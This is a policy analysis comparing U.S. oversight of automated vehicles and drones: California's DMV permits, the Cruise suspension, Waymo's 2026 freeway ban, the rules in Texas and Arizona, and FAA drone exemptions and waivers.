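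On June 26, two days after the UN vote, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, the nearest US equivalent, a voluntary program in which independent assessors would have reviewed companies' safety processes. The agency had wanted the program to oversee a large share of automated driving, but industry comments led it to expect little participation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation had warned that for most companies the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. Commenters also had doubts about the independent assessors, whom NHTSA considered essential to the program.

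The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, objected for the opposite reason. Crowell reported that it wanted the program changed from "voluntary to mandatory" because it did not think unproven technology belonged on public roads where conditions are unpredictable. A mandatory program would have kept companies with weak software from opting out, but it would have needed a firmer legal basis and would still have relied on the assessors' judgment.

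The two approaches could be combined, with objective tests setting a minimum for common, well-understood situations and a safety case covering hazards specific to one company's service. The UN regulation already requires some evidence from testing. In the United States, NHTSA could make the tests a federal standard under existing law, but it would probably need new authority from Congress to require an approved safety case before a car can be sold.

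Even the tests may take longer than NHTSA hopes. Morrison aims to finish the performance requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. But in July 2026 the agency announced a $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for them, and if it runs for the planned three years, it will finish after the term ends. NHTSA also has less than three years to write tests that show a manufacturer clearly whether its vehicle passes, while the UN working party took about five years to draft a regulation that leaves many of the hardest judgments to assessors.

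## State permits for driverless cars: California compared with Texas and Arizona

There is no federal standard yet for how well software drives a car, so each state decides whether to allow driverless cars on its roads and what evidence to ask for. California makes companies test in stages and get permission before each stage. Texas and Arizona ask for much less in advance and rely more on stepping in when something goes wrong. California has also stepped in, against Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in November 2026.

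### California's permits, 2012 to 2018

In 2012 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1298, which allowed companies to test automated vehicles on public roads and required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules. The first rules, in 2014, covered only tests with a trained person in the driver's seat. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company needed $5 million in insurance and paid $150 for a one-year permit covering 10 vehicles and 20 drivers.

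California's rules for cars with an empty driver's seat took effect on April 1, 2018 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*, 2018). The DMV had the same problem with its wording that NHTSA had with the federal standards, and it deleted a reference to "a natural person sitting in the vehicle's driver's seat" from one definition (California DMV, 2018). To remove the driver, a company had to provide a communication link to a remote operator, a way to show the owner's details after a collision and a plan for dealing with the police (CalChamber Alert, *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*). The 2018 rules did not allow driverless trucks.

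Since then, a company has moved through three DMV permits:

1. Testing with a safety driver, who sits at the controls and takes over when necessary.
2. Driverless testing, with nobody at the controls.
3. Deployment, which allows the public to use the vehicles outside a test program.

A testing permit lasts two years. A deployment permit has no end date, so the DMV has to restrict, suspend or revoke it if the vehicles turn out to be unsafe.

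A robotaxi company that wants to charge for rides in California needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates limousines and ride-hailing services, in addition to its DMV permit. In 2018 the commission set up pilot programs in which companies could carry passengers for free, and in November 2020 it created permits for paid driverless service. The commission requires each company to have a passenger safety plan.

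A company that wants to expand may therefore need two approvals. The DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area on November 21, 2025, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval before it could serve San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On August 14, 2026, commission staff approved an updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*. California cities issue no permits for driverless cars and can only try to persuade the two state agencies.

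### The Cruise crash and suspension

By the summer of 2023, Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco but could charge for them only at night and in part of the city. On August 10, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had opposed this, largely because driverless cars kept getting in the way of firefighters. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to cut its fleet in half during an investigation, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

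At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began pulling over to the curb. It dragged the woman, who was pinned underneath, about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour.

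A human driver in the Cruise car's position might also have hit the pedestrian, but the software made a poor decision when it moved the car again afterward. An attentive person who felt the impact would almost certainly have checked where she was before driving on.

Cruise met with the DMV and other agencies the next day and showed them video. The DMV later said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and it learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the complete video on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

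Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had planned to play the full video without explaining it. The firm thought a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. Even on this account, which is more favorable to Cruise, employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it, so officials had to notice the most important fact about the crash themselves. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA.

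On October 24, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver. The DMV gave three legal grounds: the vehicles were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public. The commission suspended Cruise's permits for driverless passenger service the same day, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

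Under the current rules in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency can still immediately suspend the permit of a manufacturer that has misrepresented "any information related to safety" of its driving system. A company can therefore have its permit suspended for hiding a fault, even if it might have kept the permit by disclosing it. This power matters because the DMV depends on companies for most of what it knows about their software.

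In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million over its reporting of the crash. That November it also admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. These penalties were tiny compared with the billions of dollars GM had put into Cruise. The suspension did Cruise far more harm because it ended the company's paid driverless service in its main market. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

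The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. Its suspension removed every driverless Cruise car from California roads, whereas in August the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet and the company had complied. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, gave the DMV formal powers short of suspension. These "incremental enforcement measures," as the Assembly Transportation Committee called them, include limits on where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive.

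### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV proposed a full revision of its rules on April 25, 2025, and changed the text twice after public comments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The rules received final approval on April 28, 2026.

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company testing vehicles rated under 10,001 pounds must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. Heavier vehicles, which the state previously excluded, need 500,000 miles in each phase. Up to 400,000 of those miles per phase can be driven in other states if the company submits the same reports that California would require.

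Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for 10 hours a day could cover 50,000 miles in 20 days. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so even 100,000 miles without a serious crash would reveal almost nothing about how often the software might cause a fatal crash. The requirement is more useful for exposing frequent problems, such as cars that stop in intersections or brake for no reason. The company must also test across its whole operational design domain, so it can't drive all the miles on one easy route.

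The DMV has to rely more heavily on the company's description of its safety case, which must cover:

- functional safety, meaning what happens when a part fails
- the safety of the intended function, meaning hazards that arise even when every part works as designed
- artificial intelligence safety, meaning risks specific to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. To approve a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The law firm Covington pointed out that the rules do not define that term.

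California can make this kind of judgment because, unlike NHTSA, it approves each company in advance. The DMV acknowledged that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, and it asks companies to describe their evidence because the evidence itself may be too technical and voluminous. If the DMV reads only the description, it could miss a flaw in the data.

A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again before it makes any of seven kinds of change. It needs approval to:

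- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- enter a new area
- remove a condition on the permit
- add a new vehicle model
- operate on different days or at different hours

For most vehicles, an application also requires 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case.

California requires a company to apply before it starts service an hour earlier on Sundays, but not before it installs a new version of its driving software, even though an update can change how the whole fleet behaves overnight. NHTSA's conditions for Zoox do require the company to report major software releases. California's omission is understandable, since companies update their software often and the DMV could not review every version. Requiring approval only for updates that change how a car responds to pedestrians, construction zones or emergency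 vehicles would have been more manageable.

The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every disengagement, meaning each time a test driver or the system switched off automated driving. It did so because the reports did not distinguish a cautious test driver who took over early from one who prevented a crash. Companies now report events such as hard braking, driverless cars getting stuck, and failures that stop the system from driving reliably.

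Several provisions address problems that San Francisco's firefighters had complained about. A company must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, and its staff must be able to immobilize a car, move it or let a responder move it. Local emergency officials can send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars, which is called emergency geofencing. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, though a car already inside may take longer to get out.

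### A notice in place of a ticket

On September 27, 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had apparently made an illegal U-turn. They contacted the company because there was no driver to cite, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*.

Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote Assembly Bill 1777, originally wanted police to cite driverless cars "just like a human behind the wheel" (Phil Ting's office, 2024). The Judicial Council of California (2024), which sets policy for the state's courts, objected that traffic penalties "are designed for individuals and not companies." It feared that a court might penalize a manufacturer for failing to appear when the manufacturer had not yet received the ticket.

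Traffic courts enforce their decisions partly by suspending driver's licenses or garnishing wages, and neither method clearly works on a manufacturer. In a letter quoted by Mission Local, the council argued that the DMV could deal with a dangerous vehicle sooner through an administrative process. Ting made a similar argument about the points system, under which a human driver with too many violations loses their license. A company has no driver's license, but it could lose its DMV permit.

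Lawmakers therefore replaced the ticket with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which police have been able to issue since July 1, 2026. It works as follows:

1. An officer sees an apparent violation and confirms that the software was driving.
2. The officer records the violation, the time, the place and the license plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers and may also give it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
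3. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV. If the officer marked it for priority review because the driving endangered someone, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV can ask for the car's sensor data, its steering and braking commands, and video.
5. The DMV can use what it learns when it decides whether to restrict or suspend the permit.

The main criticism is that the notice carries no fine, so a company whose driverless car makes an illegal U-turn only has to fill in a form, while a human driver would be fined. Piedmont Exedra noted that the legislation sets no specific punishment, and the DMV's rules do not add one.

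Fining a company is easier than it may seem. San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, and collected $957,008, or about $115 a ticket (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*). Parking tickets go to the vehicle's owner, so the city doesn't need to identify a driver. California could have made permit holders liable for moving violations in the same way.

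But the parking tickets also suggest that ordinary fines would not change much, because a $115 fine is a small operating cost for a company that gives half a million rides a week. Waymo received almost as many tickets in the first six and a half months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Its fleet was growing, so the number of tickets per car may not have risen, but the fines clearly did not end the problem.

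The notice is better suited to finding out why a car broke the law. One human driver's illegal U-turn doesn't make other drivers more likely to make one, but a software error that causes an illegal U-turn may cause the same mistake in every car with that software. Data from a single incident can help the DMV find the error, and the threat of losing a permit gives the company a stronger reason to fix it than a fine would.

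That threat works only if the DMV is willing to act. The rules on notices set no number of violations that triggers a review, so a company could accumulate dozens without consequence. A published threshold would make the system more predictable, and measuring it per million miles would avoid penalizing a company merely for having more cars. The legislature could also combine the notice with larger fines for repeated violations of the same kind.

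### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's freeway service, which opened to the public in November 2025, soon tested the new powers. Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company's federal recall, filed in June, followed 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo began returning to freeways on July 29, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). It had updated its software by then.

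The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

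On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

Those words have legal consequences. The DMV must normally give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act at once. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The rules specifically allow the DMV to restrict the type of road, so it could keep Waymo off freeways without touching its service on city streets. (One of the two provisions on immediate restrictions mistakenly refers to a hazard from "testing" in a section about deployment. The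 other refers to deployment, which covers Waymo's paid rides.)

The order came six days after the Burlingame incident and two days after the last incidents on Waymo's list. The DMV acted much faster than it had in suspending Cruise, even though Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these cases. But the DMV had known about the danger since at least May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quoted the agency as saying that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Those measures had failed, so construction workers were exposed to the same hazard again.

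The DMV also did not promptly publicize the order, which became public on November 17, six days after it took effect. Waymo then said it had stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so on those roads it is back to the first stage of California's process.

Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that Waymo filed two federal recalls within days of the announcement, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, a software problem Waymo had fixed before filing. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of November 30 Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

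Before its cars can return to California freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they will meet, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The DMV has not set a date for a decision or said how much evidence it wants. The amount it requires will decide whether the second return is more reliable than the first. Software that handles the 11 recorded closures correctly in simulation might still fail at a twelfth with a different arrangement of cones.

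The DMV could have gone further and suspended every Waymo, because its rules allow it to immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system, and the freeway recall covers the whole fleet. A complete suspension would have been excessive, since the fault concerns freeways and the cars no longer use them. Restricting one type of road dealt with the known danger and left the rest of the service running. The DMV did not take this approach with Cruise, but it believed that Cruise had misled it, so it could not rely on the company's account of which situations were safe.

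### Texas and Arizona

Governor Doug Ducey opened Arizona's roads to automated vehicles through executive orders. His order of March 1, 2018, allowed cars with nobody inside if the company first submitted a written statement to the state transportation department. The company had to state that its vehicles met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and could reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if the system failed. The legislature wrote similar conditions into law in 2021. A company that charges for rides also needs a state ride-hailing permit. Arizona does not require a minimum number of test miles or review a safety case.

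On March 18, 2018, less than three weeks after Ducey's order, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had a safety driver, so the order's new conditions for empty cars did not apply. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in the state on March 26, eight days after the crash, which was faster than California acted against Cruise. But the decision came from the governor's office, without the hearing deadlines or the conditions for lifting a restriction that California's rules now include.

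Texas's first law on driverless cars, passed in 2017, allowed them to operate without a permit if they could follow traffic law, complied with federal law, carried a recording device, and were registered and insured. For traffic violations, the law treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, even if the owner was not in the car. It also barred cities from adding their own rules.

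Texas had no state permit for driverless vehicles until a second law, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, required companies that run them commercially to get state authorization. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles wrote the rules and began requiring the authorization in 2026. An applicant must confirm that its vehicles meet many of the 2017 law's requirements and can reach a minimal risk condition. It must also supply a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicles. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public.

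| | California | Texas | Arizona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | Permit, after tests with a safety driver | No testing permit | Written statement |
| Before commercial driverless service | 100,000 test miles for a car, a safety case and a DMV permit, plus a commission permit to charge fares | State authorization based largely on the company's own statements | Written statement, plus a ride-hailing permit to charge fares |
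| After a traffic violation | Notice to the company and the DMV, with no fine | Citation to the operator, which is the company | Citation to the company |
| After a safety problem | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | State can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization | State can order the company to stop |

Texas and Arizona handle traffic tickets more simply than California does, because they hold a company responsible as if it were the driver. The company can at least be fined for a violation, though this does not resolve the Judicial Council's concern that traffic penalties work poorly on companies.

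The bigger weakness of the Texas and Arizona rules is that they depend on what companies tell the state. For example, Tesla's Cybercab runs in Austin, and Texas requires driverless vehicles to comply with federal law. Tesla says the Cybercab does, and NHTSA is investigating whether that is true. Texas's authorization can't settle the question because it is based on Tesla's own statement. California did nothing about Zoox's disputed certification either, but it would at least learn more about how the cars drive from the safety case and test reports it requires.

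The freeway incidents show the same difference. Some of the spring incidents happened in Phoenix, so Arizona's road crews were also in danger. In November Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in Phoenix and Austin, and it can resume them without first proving anything to a state agency, unless one intervenes. In practice California's order protected people in other states because Waymo preferred to stop everywhere, which another company might not have done.

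### What companies, cities and unions want

Companies argue that California's process is slow and unpredictable. Covington warned that a company applying for a permit change must meet new mileage and safety-case requirements, so it has to allow for the delay when it plans an expansion. Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area from October 2020, but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Part of that gap is probably due to San Francisco's denser streets, which are harder for software to handle.

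California's permits have not prevented a large service from growing. Between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state, 32.3 million of them with passengers, according to the Assembly Transportation Committee. Waymo's growth is weaker evidence about smaller companies, which may not be able to afford another round of testing whenever they want to expand. California's caution has more clearly delayed driverless trucks. Aurora, a trucking company, began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at a truck maker's request. California did not allow even tests of driverless trucks that size until 2026.

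Cities want more say over driverless cars because their police, firefighters and bus drivers deal with the cars when they fail. San Francisco's warnings before the August 2023 vote were largely about incidents that had already happened, but the commission approved the expansion anyway. In Austin, the school district recorded Waymos illegally passing its stopped buses and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off. Waymo declined, and Texas law gave the city no power to require it.

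California's geofencing rule is a better compromise than requiring a permit from every city, which would work poorly because a single trip across the Bay Area can pass through half a dozen cities. The rule lets local officials clear driverless cars from an area during an emergency, when local knowledge matters most and a delay could be deadly, and leaves the general decision on permits to the state. It does not help with a problem that recurs every school day. For that, the state could require the DMV to respond within a fixed time when a city or school district documents repeated violations.

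Covington reports that the California Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have promised to challenge the 2026 rules in court, and that leading state and federal politicians want to overturn them. Some of the rules may also be open to challenge under federal law. California requires a two-way voice device for emergency responders and a visual indicator that the software is driving, and Covington thinks these requirements could intrude on NHTSA's authority over vehicle design.

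The permits themselves are easier to defend for now, because no federal standard covers how well the software drives. If NHTSA adopts one, companies will probably argue that a state can no longer demand its own proof of the same abilities. California could still defend its power to restrict a service that keeps driving into construction zones, because states have always decided who may use their roads and under what conditions. But its requirement for a safety case would be harder to defend if the federal tests covered the same hazards.

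## Drone exemptions and waivers under the FAA

Zoox and Tesla put vehicles into service based on their own reading of the rules, but drone companies can't do this. In 2014, the FAA began exempting individual companies from rules for crewed aircraft. In 2016, it adopted Part 107, a general rule for small drones, and has since waived parts of it thousands of times. Drone delivery companies have had to qualify as air carriers.

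### The film companies of 2014

Section 333 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 let the Secretary of Transportation allow certain drones to fly without an airworthiness certificate while the FAA was still writing rules for them. The Secretary had to consider the drone's size, weight, speed and operating area, and find that it posed no threat to other airspace users or national security. The FAA used its ordinary exemption power to excuse companies from other rules. To get one of these exemptions, a company had to show that its flights would not reduce safety, or would be at least as safe as flights under the rules.

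On September 25, 2014, the FAA exempted six film and television production companies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions* (2014). One of them, Astraeus Aerial, had applied four months earlier to fly an eight-rotor camera drone weighing less than 55 pounds. Its application listed more than a dozen rules, and the FAA's *Exemption No. 11062* (2014) addresses them one by one.

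| Rule for crewed aircraft | Problem for the drone | FAA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The word "experimental" near each cabin entrance, in letters at least two inches high | It has no cabin and little room for the letters | No exemption necessary, because the rule covers only aircraft with experimental certificates |
| Certificates on board | Nobody on board can show or read them | No exemption necessary, because the papers can stay at the control station |
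| An altimeter set before departure | It may measure altitude by GPS | Exempt, if the pilot sees the altitude on a screen |
| Enough fuel for an extra 30 minutes | Flights could last only about 10 minutes | Exempt, if the drone lands after 30 minutes or at 25 percent battery |
| A distance of 500 feet from people | The film crew stands much closer | Exempt for crew members who accept the risk |
| A commercial pilot certificate for paid flights | The training is for crewed aircraft | Exempt, if the pilot has a private certificate and experience with drones |

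The rule on papers prohibits flying an aircraft unless it has its certificates "within it". In an August 2014 memorandum, the FAA accepted that a drone's papers could stay with its pilot on the ground, because the rule was meant to make them available to inspectors and passengers. NHTSA later refused to interpret the words "foot control" in the brake standard by their purpose, although "within it" is about as explicit. But the FAA was taking a much smaller risk, because keeping a registration certificate in the wrong place can't cause a crash.

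The FAA judged whether the drone was safe enough without an airworthiness certificate by comparing it with the helicopters that film crews already used. Those helicopters can weigh 6,000 pounds or more, carry fuel and a crew, and fly close to actors. A small battery-powered drone is less dangerous to everyone. NHTSA faced a much harder comparison with GM's driverless Bolt, which would have weighed about as much as an ordinary Bolt and driven on the same streets. The FAA also didn't have to judge whether software could replace a pilot, because Astraeus's pilot would keep the drone in sight and fly it on a closed set.

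The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted Astraeus to use pilots with commercial certificates, as other paid flights must. The FAA compared the knowledge requirements for private and commercial certificates and found they covered the same fundamentals. It concluded that extra experience in a crewed airplane would not necessarily help someone fly a drone around a film set. It relied instead on practice with drones, including at least five hours on the same model. By that reasoning, even the private certificate was of limited use, though the FAA noted that its holders had to pass a security screening.

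The FAA refused to let Astraeus fly at night. The company had proposed using its film lights, but it had not shown that the pilot and observer could keep track of the drone and see obstacles and other aircraft by that light. The FAA invited it to apply again with more data.

The first grants made later ones easier. In a subsequent exemption for aerial data collection, the FAA cited Astraeus as a case "similar in all material respects" and did not repeat the whole analysis. By December 2016 the agency had approved more than 5,500 commercial drones through exemptions, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The FAA had no annual cap on exemptions like NHTSA's cap on exempted vehicles, but it still had to process a separate application from every company, even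 when the drones and flights were nearly identical.

### What Part 107 allows

Part 107, which took effect in August 2016, removed the need for most of those applications. The FAA's *sUAS Part 107 Waivers and Airspace Authorizations (DroneZone)* (2023) explains that a person who is at least 16 can fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business after passing a knowledge test and security vetting. The pilot no longer needs a certificate for crewed aircraft.

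In exchange, the rule restricts how the drone can fly. The pilot or a visual observer must be able to see the drone, and it must give way to all other aircraft. It generally has to stay within 400 feet of the ground or of a structure, and it needs separate authorization to enter controlled airspace, such as the area around a busy airport. The rule originally also prohibited flying at night or over people not involved in the operation.

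The FAA can waive many of these limits, including those on flying out of the pilot's sight, flying over people or moving vehicles, and controlling several drones at once, but a waiver isn't enough for some operations. A drone over the weight limit needs an exemption under section 44807 of the U.S. Code, which replaced section 333, according to Rupprecht Law. A company that wants to carry other people's goods for pay beyond the pilot's sight needs an air carrier certificate.

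To show that it can fly safely, a waiver applicant must describe the flight and its location, limits and procedures, and submit an analysis of the hazards and how it will reduce them, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023). Aviation Today reported in 2018 that applicants had to file 90 days before the planned flight.

### A flight beyond the pilot's sight

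An electric utility that used a drone to inspect ten miles of power line through farmland, with a single pilot at one end, would break the rule that the pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone. The rule exists because the pilot needs to know the drone's position and heading and watch for other aircraft. GPS data sent from the drone can provide its position and heading, but watching for other aircraft is much harder without a direct view, because crop dusters and helicopters also fly below 500 feet.

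Many crewed aircraft broadcast their GPS position at least once a second through a system called ADS-B Out. An ADS-B In receiver on the drone or on the ground can pick up the signal. One drone operator told GAO that its drones detect such aircraft from a few miles away. An airplane flying at 120 miles per hour covers two miles a minute, so detecting it at three miles would give the drone about 90 seconds to move.

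But crop dusters that stay in uncontrolled airspace don't have to broadcast their position, and neither do gliders or balloons. The utility could add cameras, ground radar or microphones that detect engine noise. Microphones work best in quiet, remote places, so they might suit this route. GAO's *FAA Planning Efforts Should Address How Drones Will Communicate* (2026) describes one company with FAA approval to combine ADS-B In with microphones and software that automatically steers the drone away. Another has approval to combine ADS-B In with ground radar.

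The utility would also have to plan for a lost radio link. Astraeus's drone, for example, could return to a chosen point and land by itself.

If the FAA accepted the plan, it could make the utility's promises conditions of the waiver. The waiver might cover only that stretch of line, set a maximum altitude and require the drone to land if either detection system failed. The utility would need to go back to the FAA for permission to make a different flight.

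The FAA has accepted each of these detection technologies in at least one waiver, but most of its waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) rely on ADS-B In, which can't detect an aircraft that isn't broadcasting. General aviation groups told GAO that the safest approach would be to use it with a second technology. The extra equipment adds weight, though, which matters on a small drone.

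Many operators have instead kept observers on the ground to watch for other aircraft. In BEYOND, an FAA program with state, local and tribal governments, participants made more than 44,000 flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but only about 2 percent of them without a visual observer. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports these figures from a June 2025 inspector general's audit. An observer every mile or two would cost the utility much of what it hoped to save. Flights with observers are useful practice, but they provide little evidence about how well a drone avoids other aircraft without one.

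### How many waivers the FAA grants

The FAA appears to have been strict about granting drone waivers. Between August 2016 and spring 2017, it granted just over 300 of more than 1,000 requests, according to TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process*. In November 2018, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* found that the agency had refused 73 percent of requests to waive operating rules. The agency also had a large backlog of requests to fly in airspace with crewed aircraft.

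GAO's figures for fiscal years 2019 through 2021 are similar. The FAA refused about 75 percent of applications, excluding those that companies withdrew or the FAA canceled.

Different organizations' counts of particular types of waiver do not always agree. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* reported that AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, counted 203 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in 2024 alone. The inspector general counted only 190 in total up to October of that year. Carey's *FAA Grants Nearly 2,000 Waivers For Small Drone Operations* also reported an AUVSI count, of waivers in Part 107's first two years.

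| Type and period | Applications | Approvals | Refusals | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, first two years | – | 1,960, mostly for night flight | – | AUVSI |
| All types, fiscal 2019–2021 | 17,098 | 3,492, plus 97 in part | 10,712 | FAA |
| All types, 2024 | – | 809 | – | AUVSI |
| BVLOS, up to October 2024 | – | 190 | – | Inspector general |
| BVLOS, up to December 2025 | – | More than 1,000 | – | GAO |

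FAA officials told GAO that most refusals were due to incomplete applications. In its *Waiver Trend Analysis*, the FAA says that many are "two sentences or less", which is too short to explain how a drone will avoid a helicopter. The refusal rate therefore reflects the quality of the applications more than the danger of the flights.

The FAA made it hard to write a good application. In its guidance, the agency asked for detailed procedures to prevent collisions but gave no examples of ones it would accept. Nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the agency had not made clear how to satisfy its requirements, and ten had received conflicting information or opinions from different FAA offices. One office told a company that its waiver would be approved, and another later told the company that it would not.

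Industry groups wanted the FAA to publish standard scenarios, each with a risk assessment and precautions the agency would accept. FAA officials answered that the law limited how far they could standardize waivers, because a waiver is by nature an exception. They also said they were still working out how to assess detection technology that had no industry standard. The second reason is more convincing, at least for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

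The FAA has standardized approvals for some work it considers less risky. Under an exemption for crop-spraying drones, applicants for an operator's certificate only have to submit one form and an exemption number. There were 122 certified operators in March 2023, and the FAA had received no reports of accidents or injuries among them. The agency now counts more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators.

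The FAA checked compliance much less closely than it reviewed applications. In 2018 the inspector general found that the agency had inspected few waiver holders. The FAA therefore had little assurance that operators were following the conditions of their waivers, and it lacked information that could have helped it write rules.

### Night flight becomes routine

Night flight shows how waivers can lead to a rule. The FAA refused Astraeus's request to fly at night in 2014, and Part 107 prohibited night flying in 2016 except with a waiver. Night waivers made up most of the 1,960 waivers the agency issued in Part 107's first two years.

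In January 2021, the FAA published amendments that let anyone flying under Part 107 do so at night without a waiver if the pilot has completed a test or training that covers night operations and the drone carries a flashing anti-collision light visible for at least three statute miles. The light makes the drone easier to see for its pilot and the pilots of other aircraft, while the training covers hazards the light doesn't reveal, such as unlit wires.

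The same amendments allow some flights over people and moving vehicles, and they define four categories of drones for routine flights over people. Operators that don't meet the conditions can still apply for a waiver, so the FAA did not have to write a rule that covered every case.

The change probably eliminated much paperwork. In fiscal years 2019 through 2021, the FAA approved an average of more than 1,100 waivers a year. AUVSI's figures imply only about 230 approvals in 2023, before the number rose again in 2024. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but a large drop would be expected once operators no longer needed the most common type of waiver.

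It is unclear how much the FAA learned from the waivers. Officials told GAO that they had based the 2021 rule on lessons from earlier applications, but they could not document which lessons they used or how. The FAA had no formal process for drawing lessons from waivers, and its database had no searchable field for identifying the more complex flights. The agency may well have learned a lot informally, but without a record, outsiders can't tell whether it found night flights to be safe or received no reports that they were unsafe.

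Night flight was also unusually easy to turn into a rule, because the same light and training work whether the pilot is photographing a wedding in Ohio or inspecting a roof in Arizona. Flight beyond the pilot's sight depends much more on local air traffic, on terrain that can block ADS-B signals, and on technology that the FAA was still learning to evaluate. The FAA did not propose a general rule for such flights until August 2025.

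### Delivery drones as air carriers

A company that delivers packages for others by drone, beyond the pilot's sight, must get an air carrier certificate and operate under Part 135, the rules for charter flights and other small air carriers. FAA officials told GAO in its 2023 review that this was the only way small drones could make such deliveries. The company must complete the same five-phase certification process as an operator of crewed aircraft.

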